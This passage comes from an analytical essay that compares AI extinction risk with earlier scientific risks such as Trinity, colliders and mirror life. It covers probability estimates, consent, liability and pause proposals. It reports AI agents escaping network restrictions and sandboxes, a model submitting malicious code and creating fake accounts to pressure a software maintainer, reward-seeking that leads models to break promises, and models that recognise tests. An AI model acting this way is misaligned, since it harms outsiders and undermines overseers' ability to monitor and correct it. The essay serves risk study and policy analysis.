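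Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging extinction risk makes people less willing to invest in preventing it. Prevention is a form of saving, and someone who thinks the world may end soon has less reason to save for a distant future. This claim about incentives does not weaken Jones's estimate of what prevention would be worth.

### Where the probabilities come from

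All of these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and most of the available figures come from asking people. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Among those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median answer was 5 per cent. Others were asked how likely the same outcome was to happen because people could not control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. The second possibility is included in the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that the wording alone doubled the answer.

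In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with good records gave a median probability of 0.38 per cent that AI would cause extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent among the AI specialists who took part. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their estimates. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes a similar finding about loss of control from the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in 2025. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because it was so severe.

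The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on probability estimates of this risk at all. They accept that concrete evidence may come too late, but argue that governments have to set priorities and that nobody expects them to prepare for an alien invasion. They also think precise-looking percentages make speculation seem like evidence.

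They ask what could support a probability of this kind. One possible basis is a reference class, a set of similar past cases that someone can count. But it is hard to say which cases are similar, and the estimate depends on that choice. Suppose we count 50 important technologies, none of which ended humanity. The drug-trial rule of 3/*n* then gives an upper limit of 6 per cent, which is too high to be reassuring, and the observer selection effect weakens even that. If we instead count species that met a more intelligent one, as Tegmark does, the outlook is much worse.

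A probability might also come from a theory, as it can for asteroid impacts, but AI has no such theory. That leaves forecasters' judgement, which is hard to test on rare events. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 per cent chance, there is still a 37 per cent chance that none of them happens. We could not then easily tell whether 1 per cent was a better estimate than another forecaster's 0.1 per cent. Forecasters who predict next year's elections well may also not be able to predict extinction well.

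One reply is that if the uncertainty is too great to defend an estimate of 10 per cent, it is also too great to defend the view that the risk is negligible, or that restricting AI would do more harm than good. Another, close to Chappell's answer to Thorstad, is that a government that gives no number still implies one when it decides what to spend. Writing the number down at least lets others challenge it.

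Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The replies do not really conflict with this, and a break-even calculation can help to find such policies. Spending 1 per cent of output a year for 20 years would cost each American about $18,000. At $10 million per life, that is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's chance of being killed by AI by about 0.18 percentage points. If the AI specialists in the tournament are right, the money would have to remove about a sixteenth of the risk. If the forecasters are right, it would have to remove nearly half. (The tournament covered a longer period, so both requirements are really somewhat stricter.)

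The disagreement between the two groups therefore matters less than it seems for cheap and effective measures, but a great deal for expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest when someone uses a single percentage to justify a costly policy, and weaker when someone only needs to show that the risk is probably above some low threshold.

### Risking other people's lives

Estimating a probability also does not settle who has the right to take the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. Any sensible passenger would refuse, because the jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

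By Jones's figures, the driver is offering the three passengers five minutes in exchange for a risk that would cost them $300,000. The comparison understates AI's potential benefits, which could be far greater and could include cures for people who are now dying. A passenger with a medical emergency might well accept the risk of the jump.

The driver in the example asks before jumping the bridge, but people who build advanced AI impose whatever risk it carries on 8 billion others, most of whom have had no say. This objection does not depend on a precise probability, because jumping the bridge without asking would be wrong even if the risk were one in 1,000. Kent objected to the asteroid test for a similar reason.

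Unanimous consent is impossible in practice. If one person's refusal could stop a technology, someone who needed it could complain just as fairly about being denied it. The objection about consent is more useful as an argument about who should decide. A company that expects to profit from the technology is a poor judge of how much risk the public should bear, and an elected government is at least answerable to some of the people affected.

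### Panels that report before the evidence is complete

Two international bodies now regularly review the evidence governments need for this decision, but neither recommends policies. One, the *International AI Safety Report*, began after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UN General Assembly set up the other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025.

Bengio and colleagues explain why evidence about AI tends to arrive too late. Some of it is missing because scientists do not understand the systems well enough. Companies already have other evidence, including what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal tests, but they have commercial reasons to keep it private. Competition also encourages them to release products quickly, and much of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers.

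The evidence dilemma is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a government that is unsure whether to restrict AI can require companies to disclose what they know. Disclosure would cost much less than a ban and produce evidence sooner than waiting would.

AI companies have sometimes acted on thin evidence. In 2025 several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They treated the lack of proof of safety as a reason for precautions, much as the Wingspread Declaration recommends, though they still released the models. Twelve companies also published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Such a framework can commit a company in advance to act if it finds a specified danger. Neither the Trinity physicists nor Brookhaven made such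 a commitment. Most of the companies' commitments are voluntary.

A yearly report soon becomes outdated. Bengio and colleagues judged, from research published before December 2025, that AI systems at the time were not capable enough to escape human control. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. People stopped the agents, so the earlier judgement was not necessarily wrong, but governments had new evidence to consider within months.

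The UN panel has tried to keep pace by issuing short briefs between its main reports. In July, its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warned that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will follow instructions. In September, the panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the OpenAI incident. It then issued a brief on how countries can build their own AI expertise, listed under 20 November in UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The first full report is due in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

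The September brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable. Acknowledging the uncertainty is more honest than CERN's instruction to describe the risk as zero. But without a probability, governments have no guide to how the danger compares with others, a problem that worried Narayanan and Kapoor.

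Panel members differ in how they describe the danger. Maria Ressa, its co-chair, said in July that the risks "to our species" were too high. The day after the September brief came out, Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported a warning from the panel against "apocalyptic" rhetoric. The preliminary report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it.

The two bodies are also not fully independent of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, two members of the UN panel, were also senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*. Both bodies describe the evidence dilemma in nearly the same terms. Overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but governments should not treat agreement between the two as two separate findings.

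Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the September brief for a different reason. They think the agents did what their developers had set them up to do, since OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, closed off the legitimate ways to reach it and guarded them poorly. They argue that the panel drew attention away from the company by calling this a problem of misaligned AI. They also object that the panel used a contested story about extinction to justify concern, when the need to hold companies liable for the harm they cause would be reason enough to act.

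Liability has an advantage here because a court can make a company pay for a break-in without knowing the probability of extinction. It also gives companies a reason to prevent small failures, which might become large ones as systems grow more capable. But it works poorly against the worst outcomes. A company cannot pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns, a difficulty the panel's brief also raises, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. For those outcomes, a government would have to act beforehand, for example by requiring developers to carry insurance, allow outside inspection or meet a limit on risk before they go ahead.

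## How AI resembles and differs from the earlier cases

People had thin evidence in all of these cases, but the gaps differed from case to case. In the table, "benefits forgone" means what they would give up by holding back.

| Case | Settled theory | Natural test | Direct observations | Benefits forgone | Who decides | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | Mostly | Stars, in part | None before Trinity | A wartime weapon | US government | The bomb's own physicists |
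| Colliders | In part | Cosmic rays, old stars | No disaster at earlier machines | Knowledge | Laboratories and funders | Mostly physicists with ties to them |
| Extreme climate change | For warming, not damage | Past climates | Moderate warming | Some income | Nearly all governments | An international panel |
| Nuclear winter | For climate, not fires | Volcanoes, wildfires | Burned cities, no winter | Some military power | Nuclear-armed states | Universities, weapons laboratories, academies |
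| Recombinant DNA | Little in 1974 | Gene exchange in nature | None | Some months of research | Biologists, then the NIH | Biologists |
| Mirror life | In part | None | None | Little | Scientists and funders | Scientists, some of them former supporters |
| Advanced AI | None for what training produces | None | Misbehaviour in tests, some real break-ins | Large, perhaps including lives | Many companies and governments, repeatedly | Companies, with some outside testers |

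### No equivalent of cosmic rays

The cosmic-ray argument was useful because cosmic rays had already produced collisions more energetic than any the colliders would produce. AI has no such natural precedent. The closest substitute is the behaviour of earlier models, but companies usually build a new model to be more capable than the last, so the record does not cover the new capabilities that cause concern.

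In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company then searched an unusually large record, about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other runs, and found no other cases as serious.

Under the 3/*n* rule used in drug trials, finding no catastrophe in 481 million transcripts would put the risk below about six in a billion per transcript. But this bound applies only to the models and tasks in the record, and it depends on what the scan could catch. The scan's first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself then reviewed. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents.

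### No theory of what training produces

The Los Alamos physicists could at least calculate a limit from the size of a nucleus, whereas AI developers design the training and then have to find out what it has produced. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The resulting model might do what its developers intended, or it might do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and no agreed theory predicts which one a training run will produce.

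In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, published a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other stated the reverse. Each copy then received a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

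The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. With about 300 trials in each condition, chance cannot explain a change that large.

This is good evidence that training can create reward-seeking without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because it comes from one training run of a 2025 model without the safety training that normally follows, and the trend varied in strength across tasks. Højmark and colleagues doubt that safety training would reliably remove the problem, since a competent reward-seeker would score as well in that training as a model with the intended aims.

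### Evidence the colliders never had

AI researchers have seen small versions of what they fear, whereas nobody at Brookhaven saw even a harmless strangelet. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on and ran the model without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs (21 per cent), Mythos 5 went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and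 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm.

AISI's researchers then rebuilt the test as a simulation to find out why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The four incidents that Anthropic found are weaker evidence of bad aims than AISI's test, where the model itself came up with the excuse that its targets were simulated. In Anthropic's tests, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

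Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, did much better on a related test. Anthropic put it in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low.

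### Models that notice the test

An AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas a nitrogen nucleus reacts the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

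A simple calculation shows why this matters for the sandbox result. Suppose a model would break out in 39 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real, and never when it suspected a test. If it suspected a test 92 per cent of the time, the overall rate would be

0.08 × 39 per cent ≈ 3.1 per cent,

which is exactly what Anthropic measured. Recognising tests could therefore account for the whole improvement, without any change in how the model would behave in earnest. The calculation does not show that this happened. AISI's 96 per cent comes from different tests, and considering a possibility is not the same as acting on it.

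Anthropic examined the model's internal workings to see whether awareness of being tested affected what it did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one of its audits, up from 36 per cent for its previous model and 32 per cent for an older one. But cheema complains that Anthropic hardly says in which direction, or by how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

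Suspecting a test could make a model behave worse, though people usually worry that it will make the model behave better. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test and behaved worse. If suspicion has this effect, a model that suspects tests everywhere could be dangerous in ordinary use even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

### From a failed test to a catastrophe

These findings mainly concern loss of control. The evidence on misuse comes from other tests, which measure whether a model could help someone do harm. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on one of its biology trials, in which participants worked on a problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that work done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days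 to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model. Yet none of the participants' reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

The step from such a trial to a pandemic is still large, since an attacker would need materials, laboratory skill and a design that works. But it requires no new kind of event, because people have made biological weapons before. The trial measures how much easier AI might make that.

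For loss of control to end in catastrophe, four things would have to happen.

1. A model acts against its developers' wishes in real use, on something that could do enormous harm.
2. It is capable enough to succeed.
3. Monitoring and security fail to stop it.
4. People cannot regain control or repair the damage afterwards.

The 2026 incidents support part of the first condition. The models attacked outsiders, but they were trying to complete an assigned task, and nothing in the incidents amounts to a plan to take power. The reward-seeking study gives a reason why good behaviour might not last when nobody is grading it. On the second condition, Mythos 5 tried a serious attack and did no harm. On the third, AISI finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, which matters because a common safeguard is to have one model read another's reasoning and actions. There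 are almost no observations for the fourth condition, so the argument rests on theory and analogy, as it does for the last steps of the nuclear winter argument.

The tests have even less to do with structural harm. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic's August risk report concentrates on three catastrophic threats and leaves out others such as mass job losses. The amount of work people hand over to AI is better evidence. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of Anthropic's own AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. That increase is fast, but it comes from one company that builds AI and has strong reasons to use it. It also doesn't show whether the company could take the work back.

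### Larger probabilities, larger benefits

Much of the argument over colliders was about whether a one-in-a-billion risk matters. The published estimates for AI are mostly far higher. Even the forecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the lowest of the survey and tournament figures, would mean about 30 million expected deaths. That probability is too high for fanaticism to be a concern, and Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year is irrelevant because no one claims that AI meets it. The main weakness of the AI estimates is that they rest on judgement.

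AI's benefits are also harder to dismiss than a collider's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two solved problems in the physics of black holes and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A Mozilla engineer told Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability-finding results when his team used it to strengthen the Firefox browser. The same skill would help an attacker, so holding the model back keeps it from defenders as well as attackers.

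If AI speeds up medicine, delay could cost lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, or 600,000. Postponing it by a year would then save lives on average only if the delay lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

600,000 ÷ (8 × 10⁹) = 7.5 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 13,000. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, the figure is about one in 1,300. Both are small beside a risk of several per cent, but they refer to how much the delay *reduces* the risk. A year spent waiting to take the same gamble would reduce it by nothing.

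Companies can also give up only some of the benefits. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. The general version, Fable, blocks most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks, and vetted organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos. This is a sensible answer to misuse, since it separates users by what they are likely to do. It offers less protection if the model itself is dangerous, because vetted users would still have the same underlying model.

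### Many decisions instead of one

The Trinity physicists faced one irreversible decision, and CERN had one machine to switch on. AI developers decide again with every model. Anthropic released new top models three times between early September and 9 November 2026, or about once every five weeks. Five companies working at that pace would make some 50 such decisions a year. If each carried an independent one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a year would be

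1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

Treating the risks as independent probably overstates the total risk, because a new model often differs little from one that has already proved harmless. Unlike the Trinity physicists, AI developers decide repeatedly, so a small failure can serve as a warning before the next decision.

Competition makes it harder to act on such a warning. Suppose ten developers consider building a system that is too dangerous, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising this and stopping. The chance that all ten stop is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Whether the system gets built then depends on the most optimistic developer. The equivalent for a collider would have been ten rival laboratories, each able to switch on its own machine.

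### Two readings of the comparison

The evidence from 2026 makes a stronger case for precaution with AI than existed in most of the precedents. Berg and his colleagues had no incidents to point to in 1974, whereas AI models have attacked outsiders, and the companies that build them admit they cannot guarantee how the models will behave. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the US Senate that worries about AI systems deceiving people are no longer confined to thought experiments. He has a commercial interest in the subject because Apollo offers a product for monitoring AI agents, but AISI, which sells no such product, reached a similar view of the incidents.

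On the opposite reading, AI scenarios are too vague to meet even the standard that the collider scenarios met. Kent could divide the strangelet disaster into five conditions and ask about each in turn. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find the AI debate full of ambiguous terms, vague claims and conflated scenarios. Writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, so the criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to concerns about AI risk.

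They also set out the usual argument for extinction through misaligned AI. It is hard to specify what people really want. Almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. A system that can improve itself might quickly become far more intelligent than people, who would then be unable to correct it. These steps leave open how capable the system must be, how fast "quickly" is, and what resources it would need, so a critic has little to check.

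Another complaint is that the fear of misalignment may be impossible to refute. Physicists looked for strangelets at earlier machines and found none, which counted against the danger. When an AI model behaves badly in a test, people count it as evidence of misalignment, but when it behaves well, they may suspect that it noticed the test. The reward-seeking study points to an experiment that can get round this problem, which would otherwise be a serious fault. If a model's behaviour barely changed when its beliefs about the grader changed, that would be evidence against reward-seeking, at least on that task.

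The two readings mostly concern different parts of the argument. The early steps, in which a model ignores limits and misleads the people checking it, are now specific enough that researchers have tested them. That evidence easily meets the European Commission's threshold of "reasonable grounds for concern". The last steps, from an uncontrolled system to the death or permanent disempowerment of everyone, are much less specific than the strangelet scenario was. This vagueness makes it hard to tell which precaution would prevent them, or whether one has worked, though it does not make them improbable.

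### Companies that assess their own models

AI companies, like CERN, write the safety reports on their own machines. Johnson warned that a close-knit community of experts can control how people frame a risk, and can steer the debate by choosing which uncertainties to stress. The warning applies more strongly to a company that earns money from the product, sets the thresholds for danger and judges whether it has crossed them.

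One such threshold concerns how far AI speeds up AI research, which could make later models arrive before anyone is ready for them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold. Mowshowitz disputes that decision and says such judgements come down to "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. Anthropic had also revised this threshold in August, and a limit is worth less if the company can change it when close to reaching it, even for good reasons.

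In other ways Anthropic has been more open than CERN was. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides its argument into numbered claims and lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Anthropic has also raised its estimate of the risk. An earlier report on a model called Mythos Preview put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models", and after the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic changed "very low" to "low". One would not expect that change if the conclusion had been decided in advance, as Ellis said it was in CERN's reviews.

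But these are words, and readers may attach very different numbers to them. The August report rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose that "very unlikely" means 1 per cent and "somewhat likely" means 60 per cent. If such a model would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it, the remaining risk is

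0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004,

or one in 250. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean one in 10,000 would get one in 25,000 from the same report. Few people would call the first figure low if they heard it about a collider.

Outside checks have already helped. METR tests Anthropic's models, and AISI investigated its own incident separately from Anthropic. Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while assembling transcripts to share with METR, after its own search had missed it. Claude also does some of the checking, which is less reassuring. It reviewed the flagged transcripts in the large scan, and the August report includes its review of the risk assessment. Claude may catch mistakes that people would miss, but it is a poor safeguard against its own possible misalignment, which would also affect its reviews.

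### Proposals to pause

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, about as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium lasted. In the 1974 letter, however, biologists asked for restraint in their own work and named the experiments. Most signatories of the 2023 letter could not have trained such a system, and "more powerful" is much harder to define than a tumour virus. The companies also had customers and rivals, which the biologists did not yet have.

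A statement that the institute organised in October 2025 more closely resembles the warning about mirror life. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Like the mirror-life scientists, its supporters want to forbid something that does not exist yet and put the burden of proof on those who would build it. But companies earn a great deal from each step towards more capable AI, whereas hardly anyone profits from the steps towards a mirror cell. The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree.

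The most successful AI pause so far was a small one by AISI, which stopped its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident. It set itself three conditions for resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI had made these changes and could resume most of the work by 1 October, about two months later. As at Asilomar, safeguards were worked out during the pause, and there was a clear way to end it. AISI could pause because it needed nobody else's agreement. The pause did not restrain developers, who kept releasing models while the tests were stopped.

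Anthropic has shown more limited restraint. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos 5, but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model in-house reduces the danger that customers will misuse it. It does less to prevent loss of control because, according to the August risk report, catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers is more likely to come from the company's internal use.

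Supporters of a wider pause would also have to say what people could learn from it. Research in 2026 suggests that they could learn quite a lot without more capable models. The reward-seeking study used versions of a model from the previous year, and AISI's researchers reran an old test in a simulation and learned why Mythos 5 had misbehaved. But newer models seem to recognise tests more often, so researchers who spent a pause studying existing models could not be sure that their findings would hold for the next ones.
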